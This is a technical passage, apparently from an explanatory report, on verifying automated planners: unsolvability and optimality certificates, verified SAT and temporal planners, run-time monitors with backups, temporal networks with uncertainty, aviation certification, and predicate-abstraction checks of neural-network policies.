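A set of states can certify that a task is unsolvable if it contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. Suppose the rover's heater has failed, so the domain model no longer contains *warm-up*. The certificate could be the set of all states in which *camera-warm*, *image-stored* and *image-sent* are false. The initial state {at-base} belongs to this set. *Drive* makes none of the three propositions true. *Take-image* needs a warm camera and *send-data* needs a stored picture, so the rover can do neither in any of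 these states. The rover can therefore never leave the set, and no state in it contains the goal *image-sent*.

A checker only has to consider three actions. If the model also had 50 unrelated switches, the set would contain about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ states, but its description would be the same length. The certificate gets long when the set the planner explored has no simple description.

The software project *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a checker, written and verified in the proof assistant Lean 4, for Eriksson's certificates.

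### Proving that no plan is cheaper

For optimality, Dold and colleagues include the cost of reaching each state in the certificate. Suppose every action of the rover costs 1, and let *c* be the cost so far. Four rules are enough to prove that no plan costs less than 4:

- If *at-rock* is true, *c* ≥ 1.
- If *at-rock* and *camera-warm* are true, *c* ≥ 2.
- If *image-stored* is true, *c* ≥ 3.
- If *image-sent* is true, *c* ≥ 4.

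The checker has to confirm that the rules hold at the start, that no action can break them, and that they rule out any goal state with a cost below 4. At the start, *c* is 0 and none of the four conditions applies. Driving raises *c* to at least 1 and leaves the camera cold, so only the first rule can newly apply, and it holds. Warming the camera at the rock starts from *c* ≥ 1 and ends with *c* ≥ 2. Taking the picture requires the second rule's conditions, so it starts from *c* ≥ 2 and ends with *c* ≥ 3. Sending the data ends with *c* ≥ 4, so the last rule holds and no plan can cost less than 4.

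Dold and colleagues write such rules as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. If *c₀*, *c₁* and *c₂* are the binary digits of the cost, the third rule becomes

3(1 − *image-stored*) + *c₀* + 2*c₁* + 4*c₂* ≥ 3.

When *image-stored* is 0, the first term is 3 and the inequality holds automatically. When it is 1, the cost must be at least 3. A proof derives new inequalities from old ones in small steps, such as adding two together. Another step divides and rounds up, so 2*x* + 2*y* ≥ 3 gives *x* + *y* ≥ 2, because *x* + *y* must be a whole number. An existing program called VeriPB, which Dold and colleagues describe as formally verified, can check these steps.

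The procedure consists of two checks. A plan validator confirms that the plan is valid and calculates its cost, and a second program confirms that no valid plan has a lower cost. Neither program needs information about how the planner searched.

Dold and colleagues show how to make A\* write such a proof while it searches. A\* ignores a state when the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is too high, so the proof has to justify every estimate A\* relied on. If a bug makes an estimate larger than the true remaining cost, no correct proof of that estimate exists, and the checker will reject any attempt at one. Dold and colleagues work out the proofs for *h*^max, which uses the cost of the most expensive single goal or precondition, and for pattern databases, which store exact costs for a smaller task that leaves out some of the propositions.

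Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed two kinds of optimality certificate in 2023. One required a new planning task that could be exponentially larger than the original. The other avoided this problem but didn't suit pattern databases, because the planner might have to search the smaller task again for every estimate. Dold and colleagues' method covers pattern databases, and they conjecture that it will suit a wide range of other planners.

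They describe the extra work for A\* as modest. Checking takes time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the certificate, but the certificate can be exponentially large. If A\* has to explore ten million states, the certificate may have to cover most of them.

A lower bound is also useful when a plan isn't optimal. In the earlier example, weighted A\* returned a plan of cost 12 when the optimum was 10. A certificate that no plan has a cost below 10 would show that the plan's cost is at most 20% above the optimum, a tighter bound than the factor of 2 that the search guarantees.

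### A verified planner around an unverified solver

In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2021), Abdulaziz and Kurz verify the parts of a planner that are easy to get wrong and leave the fast search program, a SAT solver, unverified. Their planner translates the question "is there a plan of at most *h* steps?" into a logical formula, and the SAT solver searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the planner can try a larger *h*.

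For the rover, the formula has a variable for each action and each proposition at each step. One rule requires the camera to be warm at step 2 if the rover takes a picture at step 2. Another requires the rover to have warmed the camera at step 1 if the camera is cold at step 1 and warm at step 2. Without the second rule, the camera could become warm without any action, and the solver could return an invalid plan. A rule that is too strict would exclude valid plans. With a correct translation, the formula for three steps has no solution, and the formula for four steps gives the rover's plan.

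Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle that a plan of at most *h* steps always makes the formula true, and that any solution they decode gives a valid plan. If the solver finds a solution, a verified program checks it and turns it into a plan. If the solver reports that there is none, it can output a proof, and other researchers have built verified programs that check such proofs. SAT competitions require solvers to produce these proofs.

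To show that no plan of any length exists, the planner also needs an upper limit on *h*. The number of possible states is one such limit, but for 50 switches it is about 10¹⁵, far too many steps. Abdulaziz and others have verified methods that calculate tighter limits for some tasks.

The verified translator exposed errors in Madagascar, a well-established planner that also uses SAT solvers. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution although a plan of the required length existed. Checking the solver's proof would not have revealed these errors, because the solver correctly found that the formula had no solution.

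Abdulaziz and Kurz say that their verified translator is about ten times slower than Madagascar. It also often runs out of memory, because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it out. In a transport domain, the solver found solutions to 78 of Madagascar's formulas but only two of the verified translator's. In a rover domain, where memory was less of a problem, it found solutions to 270 of Madagascar's and 233 of the verified translator's. When the verified translator did finish, the solver usually needed less time for its formulas than for Madagascar's. The translator has about 1,200 lines of code, and the proof has about 17,500.

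### Unsolvable tasks with durations

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use the same design for tasks with durations. They translate the task into timed automata, which are diagrams of locations and the permitted moves between them, with clocks that the moves can read and reset. Model checkers for timed automata can already produce certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz decided against adding certificates to existing temporal planners because those planners would need substantial changes to produce short ones.

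Each action becomes an automaton that is inactive, starting, running or ending. The rover's drive can start when *at-base* is true. Starting resets a clock, and the drive can end when the clock reads 60 minutes. Another automaton moves to a location called "goal" when all the goals are true and no action is running. Wang and Abdulaziz proved that if a valid plan exists, the automata can reach this location. So if a certificate shows that they can't reach it, there is no plan.

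The proof doesn't need to show that every way the automata can reach the goal matches a valid plan. The translation checks conditions on numbers only at the start and end of an action, so the automata may reach the goal in a way that no valid plan could. The system then fails to prove that an unsolvable task is unsolvable, but it never reports a solvable task as unsolvable.

One benchmark task shows why they wanted to verify the translation. Somebody has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of one match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two seconds to mend, and the person has only one free hand, so the work takes at least six seconds. The task is obviously impossible, but its translation needs 27 conditions on clocks just to stop the mending actions from interfering with one another, and a person could easily miss an error in one of them.

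The completed system first runs a grounder, which turns each general action, such as "mend fuse *x* with match *y*", into one action for every suitable combination of objects. A verified program then translates the result into automata. An unverified model checker called TChecker searches the automata and writes a certificate, and a verified program checks the certificate.

In a 2026 revision, Wang and Abdulaziz report tests on 397 tasks from five domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory per task. Their system proved 75 of the tasks unsolvable. Among the unverified programs, nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, a version of the TAMER planner 112, OPTIC 106 and UPPAAL 66.

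Most of the 75 came from one domain, in which robots with limited batteries carry pallets. The system succeeded on 68 of 240 tasks there, but on none of 128 similar tasks in which the batteries allowed more movement. OPTIC proved 101 of its 106 before it began to search, by detecting that no robot had enough charge to move. The totals therefore depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains, and they don't show that verification caused the difference. The verified translation usually took a negligible share of the time.

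The certificates can be large. For one task about fuses and matches, the system needed about half a second and the certificate was under a megabyte. For the next task in the series, TChecker needed 140 seconds, the complete process took 427 seconds, and the certificate grew to 835 megabytes. A different search method reduced this to 242 megabytes, but the verified checker can't yet read certificates of that kind.

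The system also has limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. It doesn't allow an action to overlap with another copy of itself. Without this restriction, temporal planning can be undecidable. Numbers must be integers, and the translator has to find a finite range for each one. If it can't, the system gives no verdict.

The code and proofs come to about 43,000 lines. People wrote most of the original part, but versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that add support for numbers. Isabelle rejects a false proof step whether a person or an AI system wrote it. But about 800 of the AI-written lines define what numbers mean in a planning task, and someone has to read those, because if a definition is wrong, Isabelle can accept a valid proof of a theorem about the wrong thing.

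### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate to mean what it claims. Wang and Abdulaziz list theirs:

| Component | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| PDDL parser | The system reads a different task from the one in the file |
| Grounder | An action goes missing and a solvable task appears unsolvable |
| Isabelle's kernel | Isabelle accepts a false proof |
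| Code generator | The program differs from the one in the proof |
| Compiler, run-time software and hardware | The computer runs the program incorrectly |

TChecker isn't on the list. If it makes a mistake, the checker rejects its certificate and the user gets no answer.

Every proof in Isabelle must pass through its kernel, which is a small program. A bug elsewhere in Isabelle can make it reject a correct proof, but can't make it accept a false one. The grounder is a more likely source of error. Good grounders leave out combinations of objects that can never matter, because otherwise there would be far too many. Suppose the rover can choose between two rocks and the grounder wrongly leaves out the drive to the second. If the first rock is out of reach, the system wrongly certifies that there is no plan, even though every later program works correctly. Wang and Abdulaziz intend to verify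 the grounder too.

The other systems have similar gaps. Abdulaziz and Kurz start from a task that Fast Downward has already translated, so a user with a PDDL file also has to trust that translation. Dold and colleagues suggest using VAL to check the plan and its cost. Given the bugs in VAL, a verified validator would be safer where it supports the same features.

A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the domain model. Even a perfect validator would accept a plan that passes only because an entry is missing from the model, unless it also checked separately written safety rules, as the monitor in the EO-1 tests did.

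### Invalid plans become missing plans

Suppose a planner handles 1,000 requests, returning an invalid plan for 10 of them and no plan for 20. Engineers then place a validator between the planner and the executive, so the executive runs only plans that pass. The executive now receives no invalid plans, but it receives no plan at all for 30 requests.

If the system runs only plans that the validator accepts, the operators no longer need to extrapolate from tests to know that those plans are valid under the domain model. The validator checks the plan for a 61-minute drive directly, so it doesn't matter that this plan looks nothing like the one for 60 minutes. The operators don't need the 3/*n* bound or any assumption about the distribution of inputs, but they do depend on the validator's trusted base.

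Users who check each plan still need tests, or a proof about running time, to estimate how often the planner will return nothing. Validation leaves them without a plan slightly more often, because it takes some time and rejects invalid plans. It also doesn't ensure quality, since a valid plan can be wasteful. An optimality certificate would expose the waste, but the planner must finish a much harder search to produce one.

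An onboard validator for the Remote Agent could have rejected plans affected by the 51 incorrect-plan bugs, as long as those plans broke a rule it checked. The spacecraft would then have had to wait for another plan. The validator would not have helped with the 33 bugs that kept the planner from finding a plan in time.

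## What protects the system when a plan is late or stops fitting?

A validator can stop an invalid plan from reaching the executive, but the executive still needs a fallback when no plan arrives. A valid plan can also stop fitting the conditions during execution, for instance because the rover's wheels slip in sand or its heater fails. Checking the plan in advance can't prevent either problem, so the system also needs protection during operation.

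### A safe place to wait

A fallback is what the machine does while it has no usable plan. The Remote Agent's executive put Deep Space 1 into an idle state. Smith and colleagues explain that the spacecraft could stay idle indefinitely without harm, so a late plan only caused delay. Idling also simplified planning, which required predicting the spacecraft's state at the start of the new plan, because an idle spacecraft changes little in a few hours. After a failure, planning could start from only four idle states, depending on the camera's switch and health, so the team could test all of them.

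Tests had shown that the Remote Agent's planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of start times. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if this happened. If only the start time causes the failure, asking for a plan again a little later may be enough. But if a stuck switch makes the planner time out, it may time out on every attempt.

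Engineers have to verify that the machine can reach a fallback from any state where it might need one, and that it can stay there until a plan arrives. A Mars rover that stops and waits awake still drains its battery. If it has 60 watt-hours to spare and loses 40 watts while waiting, it can wait for 90 minutes. If the planner is allowed two hours, the battery could drain too far unless the rover sleeps or engineers shorten the limit.

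Some drones have simple fallbacks, such as "land immediately" or "return to home base". *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft* argues that a drone without a pilot needs more than this after an unexpected failure. Landing immediately is dangerous above a motorway, and a failing battery may not last for the flight home. The paper proposes an onboard planner that chooses a suitable emergency procedure, but engineers have to verify that planner too.

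On Deep Space 1, operators or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could also disable the whole Remote Agent with a single command. According to Nayak and colleagues, with this safeguard the Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or transmission capacity, or by issuing improper commands. The team tested the danger of overuse by making the Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources. To guard against improper commands, engineers reviewed records of the planned scenarios, and a program checked the records against the flight rules.

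### A monitor and a backup

In run-time assurance, a complex program such as a planner controls the system while a simple monitor checks the system's state and hands control to a backup before anything dangerous happens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using this alongside testing and proof, since neither can guarantee that the system will meet only situations its designers expected. In the best-known form, the Simplex architecture, engineers verify the monitor and the backup but not the planner, so they don't have to repeat that work when they change the planner.

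The complex "program" being monitored can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

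The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Let *A* be the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in *A*, but it is going to crash. Let φ(*t*; *x*) be the state that the system reaches if the backup takes over in state *x* and runs for time *t*. The safe set is

*S* = {*x* : φ(*t*; *x*) ∈ *A* for all *t* ≥ 0},

the states from which the backup can keep the system out of trouble for good.

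At each check, the monitor lets the planner's command through if every state the system could reach before the next check is in *S*. Otherwise the backup takes over. If the system starts in *S*, it never leaves, because a command that passes keeps it in *S* until the next check, and the backup keeps it in *S* by definition. This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works.

Engineers often describe *S* by a function *h* that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe. The planner stays in control while *h*(*x*) ≥ ε, where the margin ε allows for changes between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of setting ε to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

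### Braking before a collision

Suppose a small spacecraft flies towards a space station at 2 metres per second. Its thrusters can slow it by at most 0.1 metres per second every second, and its backup controller brakes at full thrust. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 20 metres. If the spacecraft starts braking at distance *d* from the station, it stops with a distance *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) left.

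At 25 metres from the station, the spacecraft can still stop with 5 metres to spare. But the monitor checks only every two seconds, and in that time a faulty planner could make the spacecraft accelerate towards the station. It would then be 4.2 metres closer and moving at 2.2 metres per second. It would need 24.2 metres to stop but have only 20.8, so even with full braking it would hit the station at about 0.8 metres per second.

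At this speed, the monitor must therefore take over if the distance is less than 4.2 + 24.2 = 28.4 metres, unless it can confirm that the planner's next command is harmless. The exact margin is 8.4 metres. The rule based on the fastest rate of change gives 8.8 metres, because *h* can fall by up to 4.4 metres per second. This rule therefore switches slightly too early.

The same calculation works for slower dangers, such as a draining battery. Suppose the rover's backup is to stop, stow its arm and sleep, which takes 30 watt-hours. Driving uses 100 watts and the monitor checks every 15 minutes, so the rover can use another 25 watt-hours before the next check. The monitor therefore has to stop the drive when less than 55 watt-hours remain above the battery's minimum.

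For simple systems, engineers can calculate *S* in advance. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Hobbs and colleagues warn that long simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model. A monitor can allow for uncertainty by calculating all the positions a vehicle might reach. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that switches to the backup when this set touches an obstacle or the set of positions another vehicle could reach.

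### Unlisted hazards, missing backups and false alarms

A monitor protects only against the hazards that its designers listed. The braking monitor, for example, would let the spacecraft point its camera at the sun. The monitor's guarantee also depends on its model of the spacecraft. If a worn thruster delivers only 80% of its expected force, the spacecraft needs about 30 metres to stop from 2.2 metres per second. A monitor that switched at 28.4 metres could be too late, and the collision speed could reach nearly 1 metre per second. Engineers can assume the weaker thruster from the start, but the monitor will then intervene earlier on every approach.

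The monitor and backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex program. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds.

Sometimes there is no backup to switch to. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't. Its backup might be to circle in a clear area, but it must always be able to reach one. In other cases a plausible backup exists but nobody can prove that it is always safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Such systems check proposed sequences of commands as they run, and return to a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction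 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method still needs a safe sequence to exist at the start.

An intervention can do harm. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not pull up during a landing or aerial refuelling. The developers also asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to define a nuisance recovery. An automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the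 system off.

False alarms also disrupt planning, because each switch to the backup can make the current plan useless. If every new plan takes one to four hours, as on Deep Space 1, two false alarms a day add two to eight hours of replanning. Control may also switch rapidly between the planner and the backup, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. In the braking example, the backup slows the spacecraft until *h* is large enough, the planner speeds it up again, and the backup takes over again. The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a full stop. This reduces thruster wear but interrupts the plan for longer.

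### Plans with room for uncertain durations

Most deviations from a plan aren't dangerous. For example, a drive might take 64 minutes instead of 60, so a plan with exact start times no longer fits. A flexible plan limits the times between events, and the executive sets the exact times as it carries out the plan. The Remote Agent's planner produced plans of this kind, and the executive on Perseverance can also move activities without rerunning the scheduler.

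Before the machine starts, engineers want to know that the executive can always find suitable times. They can describe the plan as a simple temporal network with uncertainty (STNU). *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs* (Hunsberger, 2013) defines such a network as a set of time points (such as the start of a drive), constraints of the form *Y* − *X* ≤ δ between them, and contingent links. In a contingent link, one time point follows another after at least ℓ and at most *u* minutes, but the executive can't choose when.

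The network is dynamically controllable if the executive has a strategy that satisfies every constraint however the uncertain durations turn out. The strategy may use only what has already happened. At minute 35, for example, the executive can't use the fact that the drive will end at minute 52.

Take three activities: a drive, a warm-up and a picture. The drive takes between 50 and 70 minutes. The warm-up takes 20, and the camera then stays warm for another 10. The heater can't run during the drive, and the operators want the picture to start within 25 minutes of the rover stopping. Let *D* be the end of the drive, *W* the start of the warm-up and *P* the start of the picture, all in minutes from the start of the drive:

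- 50 ≤ *D* ≤ 70, which the executive can't choose
- *W* ≥ *D*
- *W* + 20 ≤ *P* ≤ *W* + 30
- *D* ≤ *P* ≤ *D* + 25

No fixed timetable works. To allow for the longest drive, the heater would have to start at minute 70 or later and the picture would have to be taken at minute 90 or later. But after a 50-minute drive, the picture is due by minute 75. A flexible plan works because the executive can start the heater as soon as the drive ends and take the picture 20 minutes later.

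Now suppose a larger battery lets the heater run during the drive, and the operators want the picture within 5 minutes of stopping. The heater must start at least 15 minutes before the drive ends so that the camera is ready, and at most 30 minutes before so that the camera is still warm.

| Length of drive (minutes) | Heater must start between |
|---|---|
| 50 | minutes 20 and 35 |
| 65 | minutes 35 and 50 |
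| 70 | minutes 40 and 55 |

Every possible drive length has a heater start time that works, but the executive has to choose a time before the length is known. It must start the heater by minute 35 in case the drive is short, and no earlier than minute 40 in case it is long. These limits conflict, so the network is not dynamically controllable. If better maps narrowed the drive to between 50 and 65 minutes, starting the heater at minute 35 would always work.

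A program can find such conflicts quickly. It treats the constraints as a graph, derives new ones from them and looks for loops whose lengths add up to less than zero. Here the loop is 35 − 40 = −5, the five minutes by which the two requirements miss each other. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) were surprised to find that the problem is tractable. The fastest known method in the worst case comes from Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi (2018), in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, who proved it sound and complete. With *n* time points, *m* constraints and *k* contingent links, its running time grows as

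*mn* + *k*²*n* + *kn* log *n*.

For 100 activities with uncertain durations and 1,000 constraints, that is about 2.4 million, ignoring a constant factor. Hunsberger and Posenato made the method about ten times faster in practice (*Speeding Up the RUL¯ Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, 2022).

The check is quick only because the planner has already made the hard choices, such as whether the heater runs before or after the drive. If the network leaves such choices open, the check becomes PSPACE-complete, according to *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019), which makes it as hard as propositional planning.

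This partly addresses input sensitivity. In the earlier example, the picture reached the orbiter after a 60-minute drive but not after a 61-minute one. If the drive could take anywhere from 50 to 70 minutes, the check would reject that plan before the rover left its base. A plan that passes works for every duration in the range, including those nobody has tested.

A plan that must work for every duration in a range has to be cautious. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) proves that the deadline for a chain of factory tasks has to cover the sum of their longest durations. Ten tasks of 10 to 15 minutes each need a deadline of at least 150 minutes, even if they usually finish in about 125. Engineers can get tighter plans by assuming a narrower range of durations, but a duration outside that range can break the plan.

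### Repairing the plan or starting again

When the heater fails, adjusting the times isn't enough. Nayak and colleagues describe how the Remote Agent responded to such failures. Its executive first tried another way of doing the failed task, or requested a recovery action from a diagnosis program. It went to an idle state and requested a new plan only if that didn't work. In flight, the team simulated a camera switch stuck on. The executive couldn't turn the camera off, so the planner made a new plan that left it on.

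Repairing a plan keeps most of it and can be faster than planning again, but is no faster in the worst case. Planning from scratch is the same as repairing an empty plan, so a method that could repair any plan quickly could also solve any planning task quickly.

Whether to try repair first depends on how often it works and how long it takes compared with replanning. If a repair attempt takes *r* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, and replanning takes *R* minutes, trying repair first takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*R* minutes on average. This is less than *R* when *r* < *pR*. If replanning takes an hour, a one-minute repair that works 80% of the time reduces the average to 13 minutes, but a 20-minute repair that works 25% of the time raises it to 65 minutes. The machine also has to be safe during the attempt, so the executive needs a time limit after which it switches to its fallback. A plan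 validator can check the repaired plan from the current state before the executive resumes.

Repairing a plan and making a new one both depend on knowing the system's current state. In the Remote Agent's last flight scenario, other software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine. The Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong. The discrepancy turned out to be harmless. If it had mattered, a repaired plan and a new one would both have started from false information.

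### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation has long had formal guidance on software whose failure could kill people. The main document for airborne software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B. According to slides from the PHM Society (2010), DO-178B requires reviews of all requirements, design and code; tests based on the requirements; and a measurement of how much of the code's structure the tests exercise.

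Testing each requirement with a few cases works poorly for a planner. A tester can check "lower the landing gear when the pilot moves the lever" by moving the lever, but "produce a valid plan within an hour" covers billions of inputs. Neither a few passed tests nor high code coverage is strong evidence that the planner will meet that requirement on the untested inputs.

Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, wrote that certification assumed engineers could completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before operation. They regarded this assumption as a serious barrier to software based on AI. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reached a similar view in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored but did not adopt as policy. They defined an adaptive system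 as one that uses feedback to change its behaviour when the system or its surroundings change. That definition would include a planner that replans after a fault, although they were mostly concerned with systems that learn. They found it extremely difficult to say how the existing process applied to adaptive systems in general, but possible to do so for a specific system.

*Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* also attributes the problem to tests that assume non-adaptive software. Run-time assurance avoids some of this problem because a monitor can have requirements that testers know how to check. For example, they can test the rule "Stop the drive when less than 55 watt-hours remain" at 54, 55 and 56 watt-hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification, though they say engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

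Testing alone could not show that a planner is reliable enough for commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "trust gap" in spacecraft engineering. Mission teams won't fly autonomous software that has had little testing, which keeps it from being tested more. The paper proposes increasingly realistic ground tests, followed by flights in which run-time safeguards limit what the software can do. Engineers can then collect flight experience before they fully trust the software,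 but they have to count each intervention by a safeguard as a software failure, even if the spacecraft was never in danger.

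## What changes when the planner is a neural network or a language model?

A policy is a function that takes the current state and returns one action. The machine performs the action, observes the new state and applies the function again, without searching for a whole plan. Engineers can train a neural network to act as a policy by rewarding good behaviour in simulation. Vinzent and Hoffmann explain in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that this is attractive for real-time decisions because a single call to the network gives the next action. For the rover, a network with five inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs needs 4,672 multiplications per decision, whatever the state. A language model writes a plan as text, one word fragment at a time, so limiting the length of the text also limits the running time.

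A planner that is a neural network or a language model is no longer guaranteed to be sound. A search-based planner adds only actions whose preconditions hold, but nothing in these models enforces preconditions. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* notes that learned policies have no built-in safety guarantees.

The worst-case theorems suggest that this loss is hard to avoid. A fast, sound planner must sometimes return nothing when a plan exists, so a fast program that always returns something must sometimes be wrong. However, a policy for one easy domain may be right every time.

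### Checking a single decision

The simplest proofs about a policy cover a single decision. An engineer might want to show that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to move forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. A program takes the whole range of possible readings, calculates bounds on the output of each layer of the network, and checks that "forward" can't get the highest score. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), such tools are the most mature, but they ignore what happens after the decision.

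A small example shows why that matters. Suppose a rover's battery holds up to 6 units of charge. Driving uses 3 units, recharging adds 3, and the battery is flat at 0 or below. Training has produced this policy:

| Charge | Action | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | drive | 3 |
| 5 | drive | 2 |
| 4 | drive | 1 |
| 3 | recharge | 6 |
| 2 | drive | −1 (flat) |
| 1 | recharge | 4 |

Only the decision at 2 runs the battery flat, and whether the rover reaches 2 depends on where it starts. A rover that starts at 4 alternates between 4 and 1 forever, and one that starts at 6 alternates between 6 and 3, so tests from those two starts would both pass. A rover that starts at 5 goes to 2 and then runs flat.

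### Predicate abstraction, step by step

A program can list every state when there is only one variable, but ten variables of a hundred values each give 10²⁰ states, which is too many to list, so the program has to handle them in groups. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes a method that forms the groups automatically, using predicates, which are simple conditions such as "the charge is at most 3". States that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same group.

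For the rover that starts with a charge of 4, the program can begin with the single predicate "the charge is at most 0", which divides the states into two groups, flat and not flat. For each ordered pair of groups and each action, the program uses an SMT solver to check whether the first group contains a state where the network chooses that action and the result lies in the second group. The solver finds such a state for driving from "not flat" to "flat", because at charge 2 the network chooses to drive and the battery runs flat. Since the starting state is also in the "not flat" group, the graph of groups now has a path from the start to a flat battery that consists of driving once.

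The program then tries this path on the real system. One drive from a charge of 4 leaves a charge of 1, so the path is spurious. To exclude it, the program works out which charges would leave the battery flat after a drive. These are charges of at most 3, so "the charge is at most 3" becomes a second predicate.

The charge levels are now in three groups: flat, 1 to 3, and 4 to 6. The next suspicious path is to drive twice. This is physically possible, since two drives would take the charge from 4 to 1 and then to −2, but at 1 the network selects recharging. The path appeared only because 1 is in the same group as 2, where the network selects driving. The program therefore adds the predicate "the charge is below 2" to separate them. It also adds the matching condition one drive earlier, "the charge is below 5".

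In the third round, the groups are flat, 1, 2–3, 4 and 5–6. The policy leads from 4 only to 1 and from 1 only to 4. The groups allow every move the real system can make, so the policy is safe from this start. If the engineer also allows a start at 5, the program eventually finds the path from 5 to 2 to flat, confirms that it is real and reports the policy as unsafe.

Most of the computation goes into answering solver queries. Each neuron in the networks studied outputs the larger of its input and zero, and the solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. With 128 neurons, there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Each query involves only one decision, however, while a method that checks whole sequences needs another copy of the network for every step.

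### Small networks and twelve-hour limits

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann tried the method on 27 policies for versions of three planning domains: stacking blocks, sliding numbered tiles, and delivering packages by truck. Every network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, their best configuration proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The easiest proof, for four blocks and the smallest network, took under nine seconds. A proof for the tile puzzle with the largest network took 11 hours and 45 minutes. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, though it found some of the unsafe paths faster.

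"Safe" here means only that the policy never reaches a forbidden state. A policy can be safe without ever taking a picture, for example by recharging forever.

These proofs treat every chance event as if it could happen at the worst moment. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) instead calculate the probability of reaching a forbidden state. Counterexamples become more complicated because one path is no longer enough. Suppose the limit is 10% and the program finds three paths to a forbidden state, each with a probability of 5%. Together they exceed the limit only if all three can start from the same state.

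They ran the new method on 32 policies, again with at most 64 neurons per layer and a 12-hour limit. For 16 of them, it determined the worst-case probability of disaster to within five percentage points. That probability was at least 95% for ten of these policies and between 17% and 41% for the other six. For ten of the unfinished policies, the program established only that the probability was at least 10%. These results indicate the size of problem that the method can handle, but they don't describe policies that anyone would deploy, because the benchmarks deliberately make chance events dangerous.

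Developers often let a network choose only among applicable actions, which restores part of the soundness that search provided but makes the proofs harder. Vinzent and Hoffmann's *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* extended predicate abstraction to policies with this restriction. In the 2026 experiments, verification ran out of time or memory on 9 of the 13 policies with the restriction, compared with 7 of the 19 without it.

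For larger networks, engineers can accept a statistical estimate instead of a proof. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that runs the policy many times in a formal model of its environment and estimates how often it fails. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals. If the runs are random draws from the model, the 3/*n* bound applies, so 10,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the model's probabilities match the real environment.

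### Was the failure avoidable?

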